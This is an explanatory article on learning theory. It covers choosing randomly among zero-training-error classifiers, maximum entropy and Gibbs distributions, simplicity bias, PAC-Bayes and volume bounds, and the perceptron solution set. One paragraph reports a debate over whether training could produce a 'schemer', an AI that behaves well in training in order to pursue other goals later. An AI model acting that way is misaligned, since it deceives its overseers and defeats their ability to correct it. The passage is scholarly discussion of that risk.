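# Random choice and implicit regularisation among classifiers with zero training error

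## What does it mean to pick at random among perfect fits?

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "ship" to a photograph. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. In a neural network, these are mostly weights, which set the strengths of the connections between the network's units. Training searches for parameter values that make the classifier's labels match a set of labelled examples. A large model can usually match all the examples in many different ways, and the resulting classifiers disagree about other inputs, with some predicting well and others badly.

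One simple assumption is that training is equally likely to produce any perfect fit. Physicists who studied neural networks used this assumption from around 1990, and it is still a baseline for judging real training methods. The competing idea is that a training method is more likely to produce some perfect fits than others, even though the quantity it minimises has the same value for all of them. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias, or implicit regularisation.

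### Errors, ties and the solution set

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, introduce the standard definitions with a shopper who wants to know which mangoes at a market are good. Each mango is a point in a square, with colour on one axis and softness on the other, and a classifier marks off the region where it labels mangoes good. A linear classifier does this with a straight line. The training error is the share of already tasted mangoes that the classifier gets wrong. The true error is the probability that it gets a new mango wrong, assuming new mangoes come from the same source as the tasted ones. Nobody can compute that probability without knowing the source, so practitioners estimate it with the test error, which is the classifier's error on a test set of labelled examples kept out of training.

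Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the obvious method, taking the classifier with the lowest training error, is incomplete without a set of candidate classifiers and a rule for breaking ties.

Classical theorists could mostly ignore ties between classifiers with the same training error. If a class of classifiers has limited capacity (roughly, limited ability to fit arbitrary labels), then on a large enough sample the training error of every classifier in the class is simultaneously close to its true error. It therefore matters little which classifier with minimal training error we choose. Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than training examples, and their capacity is so large that the classical guarantee no longer gives a useful bound on their true error.

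A classifier with no errors on its training data is an interpolator. A model's solution set, which older papers call the version space, is the set of all its parameter settings with zero training error. An overparameterised model's predictions on new data depend on which setting is chosen from this set.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made the problem famous with a simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016, presented in 2017). They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 images for training. One network, a reduced version of the Inception architecture, had 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 per training image. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images.

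They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network again with the same settings. It still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten categories would give. Training took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of random labels without being tuned for the purpose.

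So the network could memorise pure noise, yet it predicted well when the labels were real. Explicit regularisation, a penalty or constraint that the designer adds to training, does not explain the difference, because the figures above come from runs without any. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised test accuracy only slightly, from 85.75% to 86.03%. Randomly cropping the images, which in effect enlarges the training set, helped more, raising it to 89.31%.

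Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only some of the labels. Their networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. Each of those networks also interpolates the images whose labels were not corrupted, so correctly labelled data have bad interpolators as well as good ones, and ordinary training tends to avoid the bad ones. A large number of parameters does not explain this, since a plain network with three hidden layers of 512 units, and slightly more parameters than the Inception model, also reached 100% accuracy in training but only 52.39% on the test images.

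*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces the puzzle to the 1990s, says the random-label experiment sharpened it, and finds no satisfactory explanation in later work. The puzzle was still open in 2026. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is organised around four questions, one of which partly concerns the preference that a training algorithm imposes.

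### The least committed choice

Suppose that the only known fact about the outcome of training is that it has zero training error. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a general rule for such situations in 1957, in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*: among all the probability distributions that satisfy the known constraints, take the one with the greatest entropy. For a distribution that gives probability p(w) to each of finitely many possibilities w, the entropy is

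H(p) = −Σ p(w) ln p(w).

Entropy is zero when one possibility has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Jaynes called the maximum-entropy estimate "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

For a solution set with N settings in it, the rule gives the uniform distribution. The proof needs one fact about logarithms: ln x ≥ 1 − 1/x for positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Put x = N·p(w), multiply by p(w), and sum over the settings that have positive probability:

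ln N − H(p) = Σ p(w) ln(N·p(w)) ≥ Σ (p(w) − 1/N) ≥ 0.

No distribution on the solution set can therefore have an entropy above ln N, and only p(w) = 1/N reaches it. With four solutions, the uniform distribution has entropy 1.39, while one that gives 70% to a single solution and 10% to each of the others has entropy 0.94. The second distribution may be right, but anyone who adopts it needs a reason to favour that one solution.

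Training often stops short of zero error. A weaker constraint fixes only the average number of training errors, at some value e. Let w now range over all parameter settings (still finitely many), and let E(w) be the number of errors at w. To maximise the entropy under this constraint, subtract α(Σp(w) − 1) and β(Σp(w)E(w) − e) from H(p) and set the derivative with respect to each p(w) to zero:

−ln p(w) − 1 − α − βE(w) = 0.

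The solution is

p(w) = exp(−βE(w)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of all the exponentials and makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics, with training error in the role of energy and 1/β in the role of temperature. The required average e determines β: the lower the average error, the larger β.

Settings with equal error always have equal probability. Each additional error divides the probability by exp(β), so as β grows, the total probability outside the solution set approaches zero and the distribution becomes uniform over the solution set. How large β has to be depends on how heavily the imperfect settings outnumber the perfect ones. If a model has 1,000 perfect settings and a million that make exactly one error, the perfect ones together hold 0.27% of the probability at β = 1 and 96% at β = 10.

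### Where the assumption came from

Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories had encountered the tie problem by the late 1980s. *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Network* (1988) calls extracting rules from examples ill-defined, since many concepts generally fit the same training set. A year earlier, in *Large Automatic Learning, Rule Extraction, and Generalization*, Denker, Schwartz and colleagues had observed that a network with more resources than its task requires has a vast number of possible solutions, and does not usually end up at the symmetric, local ones that people like.

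Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990), in *Exhaustive Learning*, dropped the training procedure from the analysis. They numerically explored the whole ensemble of networks with two-valued weights on a small Boolean problem, computing the entropy and average ability to generalise for each training set size. The method follows a population of networks that shrinks as examples are added, so it needs no starting point, gradient or learning rate. Exhaustive enumeration is practical only for tiny models. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, note that a single unit with 100 two-valued weights already has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ settings. At one setting per nanosecond, checking them all would take more than 10¹³ years.

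Three papers from the same period arrived at the Gibbs distribution in different ways. Levin, Tishby and Solla, in *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1990), derived it from the requirement that minimising the error be equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the data. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992), assumed that training is noisy, with a temperature that sets the amount of noise. Bilbro and Van den Bout, in *Maximum Entropy and Learning Theory* (1992), used the maximum-entropy argument.

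The formula is the same each time, but the claim behind it differs. If training is a noisy process that has run long enough to reach equilibrium, the Gibbs distribution is a physical prediction about where it ends. The maximum-entropy argument concerns only what to expect without further knowledge, and it cannot by itself show that training runs behave randomly. Bilbro and Van den Bout were open about betting that the details of the training procedure can be ignored, because the result may depend more on the form of the model, the amount of data, the noise in the data and the final training error. They tested this on a small network that learns a one-dimensional probability density. Over 5,000 training runs, each with 20 units and 40 examples, the errors agreed qualitatively with the prediction. They had no experience with models of more than about 50 parameters.

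The computer scientists Haussler and Kearns, with colleagues, define a simpler version of the zero-temperature case, called the Gibbs algorithm, in *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*. The algorithm starts with a probability distribution over candidate classifiers, discards those that contradict the training data, and draws one at random from the rest. Its expected error is therefore the average error of a consistent classifier, whereas the older capacity theory, as they point out, always bounds the error of the worst one. Considering the average is the main attraction of the random-choice assumption for overparameterised models, because the worst interpolator may be terrible, as the random-label experiment suggests, but too rare to affect the average much.

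Doubts about ignoring the training procedure are just as old. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues mention in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* a conjecture by Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of the capacity theory, that backpropagation (the standard way of computing gradients in a network) can reach only a limited part of the functions a network can express. If so, a uniform draw from the solution set can select many networks that training would never find.

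### A worked example in the plane

A classifier with two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), is enough to show the whole calculation. It labels a point x = (x₁, x₂) in the plane positive when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes no label, so only the direction of w matters, and an angle between 0 and 360 degrees describes each classifier. The boundary is the line through the origin perpendicular to that direction.

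Suppose the training data contain a positive example at 110 degrees and a negative one at 160 degrees. The classifier's direction must lie within 90 degrees of the positive example, so between 20 and 200 degrees. The negative example rules out directions from 70 to 250 degrees. This leaves an arc from 20 to 70 degrees, and every direction in it fits the data perfectly. The data can include more examples as long as they don't rule out any of this arc.

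The labels come from a true rule, which is called the teacher in theoretical models. Here the teacher is also a direction, equally likely to be anywhere in the 50-degree arc. New inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Two classifiers δ degrees apart disagree on two opposite wedges of the plane, each δ degrees wide, so they disagree on a fraction 2δ/360 = δ/180 of new inputs.

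If we pick a direction uniformly from the arc, which has width L, and it lands u degrees from one end, its average distance from the teacher is (u² + (L − u)²)/(2L). Averaging this over all u between 0 and L gives L/3. For L = 50 degrees, the random pick is on average 16.7 degrees from the teacher, which is an error of 9.3%.

The error of individual picks varies widely around that figure. The chance that the pick and the teacher are more than d degrees apart is (1 − d/L)², so a quarter of all picks are off by more than 25 degrees and have an error above 13.9%. The error is largest, at 27.8%, when the pick and the teacher are at opposite ends of the arc. A rule that tended to pick from the middle of the arc, for instance by keeping the boundary well away from both examples, would lower the average error.

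### What "uniform" leaves open

Sterkenburg and colleagues complain that explanations of deep learning often appeal to "simplicity" where the classical theory had a theorem. The word "uniform" deserves similar suspicion. It sounds as if it assumes nothing, which is nearly true for a finite set of solutions with no further structure. But when weights are real numbers that vary continuously and without limit, "uniform" does not by itself specify a distribution.

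An unbounded space has no uniform distribution. On the number line, for example, a uniform distribution would give every interval of length 1 the same probability, but infinitely many equal probabilities add up to zero or infinity, not 1. Picking at random therefore requires choosing a prior, the distribution from which parameter settings are drawn before any data are seen. Ge Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, confines each weight to an interval that shrinks as the layers get wider, because training works best with weights of about that size. Sollich, in *Learning from minimum entropy queries in a large committee machine*, fixes the length of each unit's weight vector, which puts the weights on spheres. Bilbro and Van den Bout treat the prior as a restriction to reasonable values, since nobody expects a trained network to have weights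 around a million.

Given a prior, a random interpolator is a draw from that prior, conditional on zero training error. The volume of a set of parameter settings is its probability under the prior, and the logarithm of the volume is the set's entropy. This agrees with the earlier use of the word, since Sollich notes that a uniform distribution over a region of volume V has entropy ln V. The most direct way to obtain a random interpolator is guess-and-check, which draws settings from the prior until one fits all the data. In the plane, with a uniform prior over directions, the solution set has volume 50/360 = 0.139, so guess-and-check takes about seven draws on average. If entropy is measured relative to a prior p₀, the maximum-entropy derivation gives p₀(w)·exp(−βE(w))/Z, which for large β becomes the prior restricted to the solution set.

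Priors that seem equally neutral can assign different probabilities to the same classifiers. Drawing the two weights of the plane example uniformly from a square centred on the origin makes diagonal directions twice as likely as directions along the axes, because the square extends further towards its corners. Drawing them from two identical bell curves centred on zero makes all directions equally likely.

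A change of coordinates has the same effect. Only the direction matters, and every direction in the arc has a positive first weight, so we can fix that weight at 1 and describe the classifier by the second weight alone. The arc from 20 to 70 degrees then becomes the interval from 0.36 to 2.75. A uniform pick from that interval lands in the lower half of the arc only 27% of the time, and with the same teacher as before, its average error is 9.8% instead of 9.3%. The increase is small because of where the arc lies. If the arc ended just short of 90 degrees, nearly all values of the second weight would correspond to directions near that end, and the average error would approach 13.9%. Nothing in the labels makes one description more natural than the other.

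How much the prior matters depends on the amount of data. Bilbro and Van den Bout deliberately skewed the prior for their 20-unit network away from the truth and found that the predicted learning curves kept almost the same shape beyond 20 examples. They did not trust their predictions when there were fewer examples than units. Overparameterised networks have fewer examples than parameters, so there is less reason to hope that the data will compensate for a poor prior.

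Finally, picking uniformly among parameter settings differs from picking uniformly among functions, because several settings can compute the same function. Consider a toy network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, where each weight is −1, 0 or 1. It has nine parameter settings but computes only three functions. Five settings include a zero and always output zero, two return the input unchanged, and two reverse its sign. A uniform pick over settings therefore gives the constant function a probability of 5/9, compared with 1/3 for a uniform pick over functions. *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1990), another Bell Labs study, explored all the possible weight settings of a fixed architecture to find the distribution they induce over input-output mappings.

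Random choice can also predict better than chance only because of this unevenness. With two labels, exactly half of all possible labellings that agree with the training data make a given new input positive, so a uniform pick among them would do no better than a coin toss.

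## Why should a random perfect fit predict anything new?

A uniform random choice among a network's parameter settings, unlike one among labellings, can predict much better than a coin toss, because some functions correspond to far more settings than others. Under some assumptions, it provably will.

### When every labelling is equally likely

Suppose there are ten possible inputs, each with a positive or negative label. That allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labellings. After we see the labels of six inputs, 2⁴ = 16 labellings still fit, because the other four inputs can have any combination of labels. Whatever the true labels of those four are, exactly one of the sixteen labellings has no mistakes on them, four have one mistake, six have two, four have three, and one has four. That is 32 mistakes in 64 predictions, so a labelling picked uniformly at random from the sixteen has an average error of 1/2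 on the unseen inputs. Seeing more labels doesn't lower this average. After nine labels, two labellings remain, and one of them is wrong about the tenth input.

A cleverer rule for choosing among the sixteen helps only if some labellings are more likely than others to be the true one. If all 1,024 are equally likely, the six known labels carry no information about the other four, and every rule has an expected error of 1/2 on those four. Theorists call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems.

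*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same thing on a larger domain. The inputs are the 128 strings of seven binary digits, and the learner sees the labels of 64 of them. About 2 × 10¹⁹ labellings of the full domain fit those 64 labels, and one picked uniformly at random performs at chance on the other 64 inputs. Only about one in 26,000 of these labellings gets at least three quarters of the other inputs right.

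### A bound without the number of parameters

Now suppose the prior gives some functions more probability than others. Let p be the probability that a random draw from the prior gives the same label as the teacher to every input that can occur. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) shows that we need to know only p to guarantee that a random interpolator predicts well, given enough examples.

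The proof treats guess-and-check as a search through an endless list of draws from the prior, written down before any data arrive. The training set only determines how far down the list the search goes before it reaches a perfect fit.

With probability at least 1 − δ, guess-and-check stops within the first k = ln(1/δ)/p draws, where p is the probability that a draw computes the teacher's function. A draw that computes this function fits every training set, so guess-and-check continues past k draws only if all k miss the function. This happens with probability at most (1 − p)ᵏ ≤ exp(−pk) = δ.

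The remaining danger is that one of these k draws predicts badly but fits the data by luck. A classifier with a true error above ε labels a random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε. It therefore gets n independent examples right with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, a fact known as the union bound. So the chance that any of the k draws is both bad and lucky is at most k·exp(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

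n = ln(k/δ)/ε = [ln(1/p) + ln ln(1/δ) + ln(1/δ)] / ε.

With this many examples, the random interpolator has an error of at most ε, except with a total probability of 2δ.

If p = 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion), ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the three terms in the brackets are 27.7, 1.1 and 3.0. About 318 examples are then enough for an error of at most 10%, with at most a 10% chance of failure. The calculation doesn't use the number of parameters. Since p enters only through its logarithm, making it a million times smaller adds just 138 examples. The search would be slow, taking up to 3.3 trillion draws, but the guarantee holds for a random interpolator however we obtain it.

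The classical version of this argument has to account for every function the model can compute. For a model with a million two-valued weights, it requires about 6.9 million examples to reach the same error.

Buzaglo and colleagues also show that, with 1,000 examples and the same values of p and ε, interpolators with an error of 10% or more fill less than 1/85,000 of the solution set's volume. This bound fails with a probability of at most 1/85,000 over the choice of training data. Both figures shrink exponentially as examples are added. The result proves a case of the volume hypothesis, the claim that interpolators that predict well fill far more volume than those that predict badly.

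The bound is consistent with the coin-toss result. If all 2¹²⁸ labellings of the seven-digit strings are equally likely, then p = 2⁻¹²⁸ and the formula requires 928 examples, although there are only 128 different inputs. A useful guarantee therefore needs a prior that gives the teacher's function a much higher probability than 2⁻¹²⁸.

A related bound replaces p with V, the volume of the whole solution set. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) use it in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. It belongs to a family of results called PAC-Bayes bounds, and it limits the average error E of a random interpolator. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set,

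−ln(1 − E) ≤ [ln(1/V) + ln(2n/δ)] / (n − 1).

The solution set contains every setting that computes the teacher's function, so V is at least p and may be much larger. If the prior gives all labellings equal probability, the settings that fit n different examples have a total volume of 2⁻ⁿ. For large n the bound then approaches E ≤ 1/2, the error rate of a coin toss. To apply the bound to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, samples the solution set almost uniformly, a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

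### Why simple functions come up so often

A random setting of a model's parameters can compute the teacher's function with probability 2⁻⁴⁰ even if the model has vastly more than 2⁴⁰ settings. Buzaglo and colleagues explain how with a toy model whose parameters are a string of bits, say 1,000 of them. A computer reads the string as the description of a classifier, stops at the first marker that means "end", and ignores the rest. Suppose the teacher has a description of 40 bits, including the marker. Every string that begins with those 40 bits computes the teacher's function, so p is at least 2⁻⁴⁰ and 318 examples are enough, whether the strings have 1,000 bits or a million.

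The advantage disappears if we remove the unused bits. Suppose we draw uniformly from all valid descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, each ending at its marker. This changes how the functions are written down but not which functions are available. Each short description now counts only once, and most descriptions are long. If no two descriptions compute the same function, every function is equally likely, and the number of examples in the bound depends on the size of the student (the model that learns) rather than the size of the teacher.

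Selecting the most probable parameter setting would not help either, because all the 1,000-bit strings are equally probable. Random choice benefits from the unused bits because a function's probability of being chosen is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that compute it.

Networks have unused parameters too. If every connection leading out of a unit has weight zero, the connections leading into it can have any weights without affecting the output. Functions that need few units therefore leave many weights free, so random weights should produce these functions more often than functions that need many units. This tendency is called simplicity bias.

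Valle Pérez and colleagues measured how often random parameters produce each function in a small network with seven binary inputs, one binary output and two hidden layers of 40 units. They drew up to 10¹⁰ random parameter settings. The probability of a function was close to 1/(88.7·r), where r is its rank from the most to the least common, and 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸, the number of possible functions. The most common function has a probability of about 1%, compared with 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if all functions were equally likely. If the formula holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but the sample could test only the top of that range, so most of it is extrapolation.

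The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity mainly by how far a standard compression method could shorten a function's table of outputs, and every function with a high probability had low complexity. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results. They had expected this pattern from a general bound on maps with many inputs per output, in which the probability of an output falls exponentially with its complexity. The bound describes what form a bias should take, but it does not prove that networks have one.

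A bias towards simple functions helps prediction only if the true function is simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their network predicted poorly when the target function was complex and essentially random. They argue that real tasks have enough structure to favour simple functions. This is plausible, but it is a claim about the world, so no theorem about networks can establish it.

Their experiment also did not show whether simplicity bias causes good prediction or merely accompanies it. Mingard and colleagues addressed this by varying the strength of the bias in ten-layer networks with the tanh activation, a smooth S-shaped function that turns each unit's total input into its output. Larger random initial weights weaken these networks' preference for simple functions. The researchers trained the networks to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs, using a variant of SGD, and tested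 them on the rest. On simple targets, networks with the weaker bias predicted significantly worse.

Even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were, by their estimate, about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so complex functions can still be more probable in total. With the smaller initial weights, the probability of each function fell with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grew, so a random network was almost equally likely to have any level of complexity. With the larger weights, the probability fell more slowly than the number grew, and nearly all random networks were complex.

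Mingard and colleagues then discarded every function above a complexity limit and varied the limit. Raising it beyond the target's complexity steadily increased the error of a function picked uniformly at random, but hardly affected the network with the strong bias. The bias therefore had much the same effect as a limit on complexity. Larger initial weights could also affect training in other ways, so the intervention does not perfectly isolate the effect of the bias, although other optimisers and loss functions gave broadly similar results. Teney and colleagues (2024), whose work Buzaglo and colleagues summarise, also found a bias towards simple functions, under several measures, in random networks without any training data.

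A dispute about AI safety also concerns whether to count functions or parameter settings. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had argued that training might produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later, partly because many more goals lead to scheming than to sincere good behaviour. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning wrongly predicts overfitting. In their example, a network learns four-digit addition from 992 problems. Almost every function that fits those problems fails on other sums, yet trained networks generalise. Evan Hubinger and other commenters answered that a proper count covers parameter settings or programs, where simple rules get a larger share because they leave more bits free. Belrose and Pope entirely reject the underlying principle of assigning equal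 probabilities. In a comment on their post, Carlsmith defended a looser version of the argument as a reasonable starting point for someone who doesn't know what training favours, and agreed that good evidence about training should override it. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) adds that the answer depends on which space we sample from, while one commenter maintains that human-friendly goals would be rare in almost any reasonable space. Counting parameter settings removes the false prediction of overfitting but doesn't settle the question about schemers, because neither side has measured the volume of parameter space they fill.

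### Students with a narrow teacher

Buzaglo and colleagues prove a theorem that formalises the argument about unused units. The weights are quantised, meaning that each takes one of Q values, including zero, and the prior is uniform over all combinations of these values. The numbers in any computer are also quantised. The teacher is the same kind of network as the student, with the same number of layers but fewer units in each. A unit whose total input is zero must output zero.

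To find a lower limit for p, they count how many of the student's parameters must take particular values for it to copy the teacher. Some of the student's units stand in for the teacher's units and need the same weights and biases (constants added to a unit's input). Their connections from surplus units in the layer below must have weight zero. All other parameters are free. If m parameters are fixed this way, then p is at least Q⁻ᵐ, so ln(1/p) is at most m·ln Q.

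A student with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output has 1,023,001 parameters. If the teacher's hidden layers have 20 units each, matching it requires particular values for 420 of the student's parameters in the first layer, 20,020 in the second and 1,001 in the output layer, or 21,441 in total. With four possible values per weight and the same ε and δ as before, about 297,000 examples are enough, which is less than a third of the number of parameters. The classical count over all functions would require about 14 million.

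Most of the 21,441 values are zeros that disconnect surplus units. The number falls further if each unit has an extra parameter that multiplies its total input, as in some common designs, because setting that one parameter to zero can then turn the unit off. In this example, 4,822 particular values suffice, and the requirement drops to about 67,000 examples. The part of the count that depends on the student's width now grows in proportion to that width, instead of to the product of the student's and the teacher's widths.

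Nobody knows whether a sufficiently narrow teacher exists for real data, so Buzaglo and colleagues worked backwards from the size of ImageNet and the actual test errors of two standard networks. For ResNet-50, which has a test error of 25%, the bound would hold if a teacher 5% as wide, with about 159,000 parameters, could label the images correctly. They note that standard training might not find such a network even if it existed. The calculation shows that the theory is compatible with practice but does not explain why ResNet-50 predicts well.

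The proof fails at its first step without quantised weights, because a random draw of real-valued weights usually has zero probability of matching the teacher's function exactly. This makes p zero and the bound infinite. For networks with one hidden layer, Buzaglo and colleagues instead assume that every training example lies at some minimum angle from the boundaries of the teacher's units. Weights close to the teacher's then give the training set the same labels. A minimum angle of one degree adds about as much to the bound per teacher weight as allowing each weight 57 possible values. On random data from a normal distribution, however, the angles they observed were near the limit of numerical precision, and the result was no better than with quantised weights.

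Whether a random perfect fit predicts well also depends on the form of the model. Some matrix factorisation models, which fill in a partly known table by multiplying matrices, predict poorly when the fit is chosen at random.

Even in its best form, the bound grows with the student's width, so it gives no guarantee for infinitely wide networks, which theorists often study because their mathematics is simpler. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, remove this limitation for one way of scaling the weights. The probability that a random network of width N approximates the target to a given accuracy shrinks roughly as exp(−sN), where s measures how unlikely the target is under the prior. For a fixed number of layers and d binary inputs, they prove that three conditions are equivalent: the number of examples needed at infinite width grows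 at most polynomially with d, s grows at most polynomially with d, and a network of polynomial width can compute the target to small error. Targets that no network of moderate size can compute are therefore also hard to learn by random choice, a converse that Buzaglo and colleagues do not have. The theorem concerns a Gibbs distribution over weights, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that ordinary training reaches it.

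### Perfect fits to noisy labels

Real datasets contain wrong labels. The teacher then fails to fit the training set, and the argument based on p no longer applies. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, use the volume of the solution set instead. In their model, each label differs from the teacher's with probability q, which is less than 1/2. One part of a student can copy the teacher while another part memorises which labels are wrong. A list of the wrong labels among n examples requires about n·H(q) bits, where

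H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

For q = 0.1, H(q) is 0.47 bits per example. The main technical step is a construction that memorises the wrong labels with about n·H(q) two-valued weights, close to the minimum possible. Since surplus units can again be switched off, the solution set has a volume of at least about 2^(−n·H(q)). Putting this volume into the PAC-Bayes formula gives an error of at most about 1 − 2^(−H(q)), or 27.8% when a tenth of the labels are wrong.

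When labels are wrong with the same probability q for every input, Harel and colleagues prove the sharper result that a random interpolator's expected error approaches 2q(1 − q), which is 18% for q = 0.1. This error is measured against test labels that are as noisy as the training labels, so even the teacher has an error of 10%. The formula is what we would get if the interpolator and the test label each differed from the teacher independently with probability q. Against correct labels, the interpolator is therefore wrong 10% of the time. Fitting the noise thus reduces accuracy by about the noise rate. Researchers call this tempered overfitting, as opposed to benign overfitting, which does no lasting harm, and catastrophic overfitting, which leaves predictions no better than chance.

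The smallest network that fits the data approaches the same error, so searching for a small network gains nothing over random choice in this limit.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Inputs and weights must be binary, the network must have at least 16 layers, and repeated inputs must be rare so that contradictory labels don't make a perfect fit impossible. Each layer must also have more than about n^(3/4) units, where n is the number of examples. For a million examples, that is about 32,000 units per layer, before some logarithmic factors. But the bound is informative only if the total number of units is well below the number of examples, and 16 layers of that size contain about half a million units. The theorem is therefore best read as a description of what happens as n grows without limit. The general bound also becomes weaker when weights can take more than two values, because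 the proof doesn't use the additional values.

### An error of exactly zero

At the opposite extreme, the problem has no noise, and the training data give the teacher's numerical output exactly. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) proves that in this setting, once a random interpolator has enough examples, it computes the teacher's function exactly. The proof counts dimensions because, with real-valued weights, it can't rely on a positive probability of matching the teacher.

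A model with D parameters has a D-dimensional parameter space, and each example is an equation that the parameters must satisfy. The settings that compute the teacher's function satisfy every equation, so they stay in the solution set, where they form a subset of dimension D₀. Each new example lowers the dimension of the set of other solutions by at least one, so after n examples that dimension is at most D − n. When n reaches D − D₀ + 1, it is less than D₀. The wrong solutions then have zero volume within the solution set, just as a curve has zero area, so a random pick avoids them with probability 1.

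For instance, a model that multiplies its input by a and then by b has two parameters. If the teacher multiplies by 6, the settings that match it form the curve ab = 6, which has dimension 1, so the theorem guarantees success with two examples. This is only an upper limit, and here one example with a non-zero input is enough.

For ordinary networks with a narrower teacher of the same depth, the limit on the number of examples needed is one more than the number of particular values in the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues. The student with two layers of 1,000 units would need at most 21,442 examples to reach zero error, compared with 297,000 for an error of 10% in the classification problem. The numbers differ because an exact real number can carry unlimited information, while a label with two possible values carries at most one bit.

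That also explains why the theorem doesn't extend to classification. A label only requires the output to be on one side of a threshold, which usually removes part of the parameter space without lowering its dimension. The proof also needs its other assumptions. If the outputs contain noise, or if no setting of the student's parameters computes the teacher's function, an interpolator can't be exactly right. The model must also be analytic, that is, described by a convergent power series around every point. Networks with tanh units are analytic, but those with the popular ReLU activation are not, because ReLU has a kink at zero.

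Real training rarely reaches a loss of exactly zero, so Yoshida and colleagues also prove that settings close to the solution set have a small error with high probability. They checked this on networks with two, four and six linear layers, using guess-and-check to collect 1,000 settings with a training loss below 0.01. The test losses were consistent with the predicted number of examples, although they did not reach zero. Guess-and-check required too much computation for a small classifier of handwritten digits, so they used Adam, a common gradient-based method, instead. These results also agreed with the theory, and a gradient-free search gave similar results, but neither method guarantees a uniform sample from the solution set.

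## How good is the typical perfect fit in a linear model?

The guarantees for random interpolators only put an upper limit on their error. For linear classifiers, theorists can calculate the actual error, and the share of solutions that do better or worse, when the inputs come from a simple random source. A linear classifier, which physicists call a perceptron, labels an input x positive when w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d > 0. The earlier classifier in the plane was the case d = 2.

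### The volume of the solution set

In d dimensions, the possible weight directions form a sphere instead of a circle, and the natural prior is uniform over this sphere. Each training example rules out half of the sphere, and the solution set is what remains after all n examples. Malatesta (2023), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, points out that this set is convex, meaning that the shortest path on the sphere between two solutions passes only through other solutions. The solution set is therefore a single patch without holes, which is not true of perceptrons with two-valued weights.

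Physicists call the volume of this patch the Gardner volume, after Elizabeth Gardner, who found a way to calculate it in 1988. Physicists already had methods for systems with many fluctuating parts and fixed random interactions. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013) explains that Gardner's new idea was to treat the weights as the fluctuating parts and the training examples as the source of the fixed randomness.

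The result depends mainly on the ratio α = n/d, the number of examples per dimension. Theorists let n and d grow together while α stays fixed. The model is overparameterised when α is below 1. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that with completely random labels, a perfect fit almost always exists if α is below 2 and almost never exists if α is above 2. If a linear teacher supplies the labels, a perfect fit always exists, because the teacher itself is one.

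When a teacher provides the labels, each new example multiplies the volume of solutions by the share of current solutions that label it correctly. On average, this share is one minus the error of a random interpolator. Each early example therefore roughly halves the volume, which shrinks more slowly once the solutions mostly agree with the teacher. After 100 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the volume is around 10⁻³⁰, so guess-and-check is impractical.

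The volume is a product of many random factors, so its average can be far from its typical value. Suppose each factor is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The average product of 100 factors is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, but a typical product has about 50 factors of each kind and is near 10⁻⁵². The average is much larger because a few rare sequences with unusually many factors of 0.9 dominate it. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain that one should average the logarithm of the volume instead. The logarithm is a sum of many terms, so it stays close to its average for almost every training set.

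### Why nearly all solutions have the same error

If the inputs have no preferred direction, a classifier at an angle θ from the teacher disagrees with it on a fraction θ/π of new inputs, just as in the plane. The typical error therefore depends on which angles are common in the solution set.

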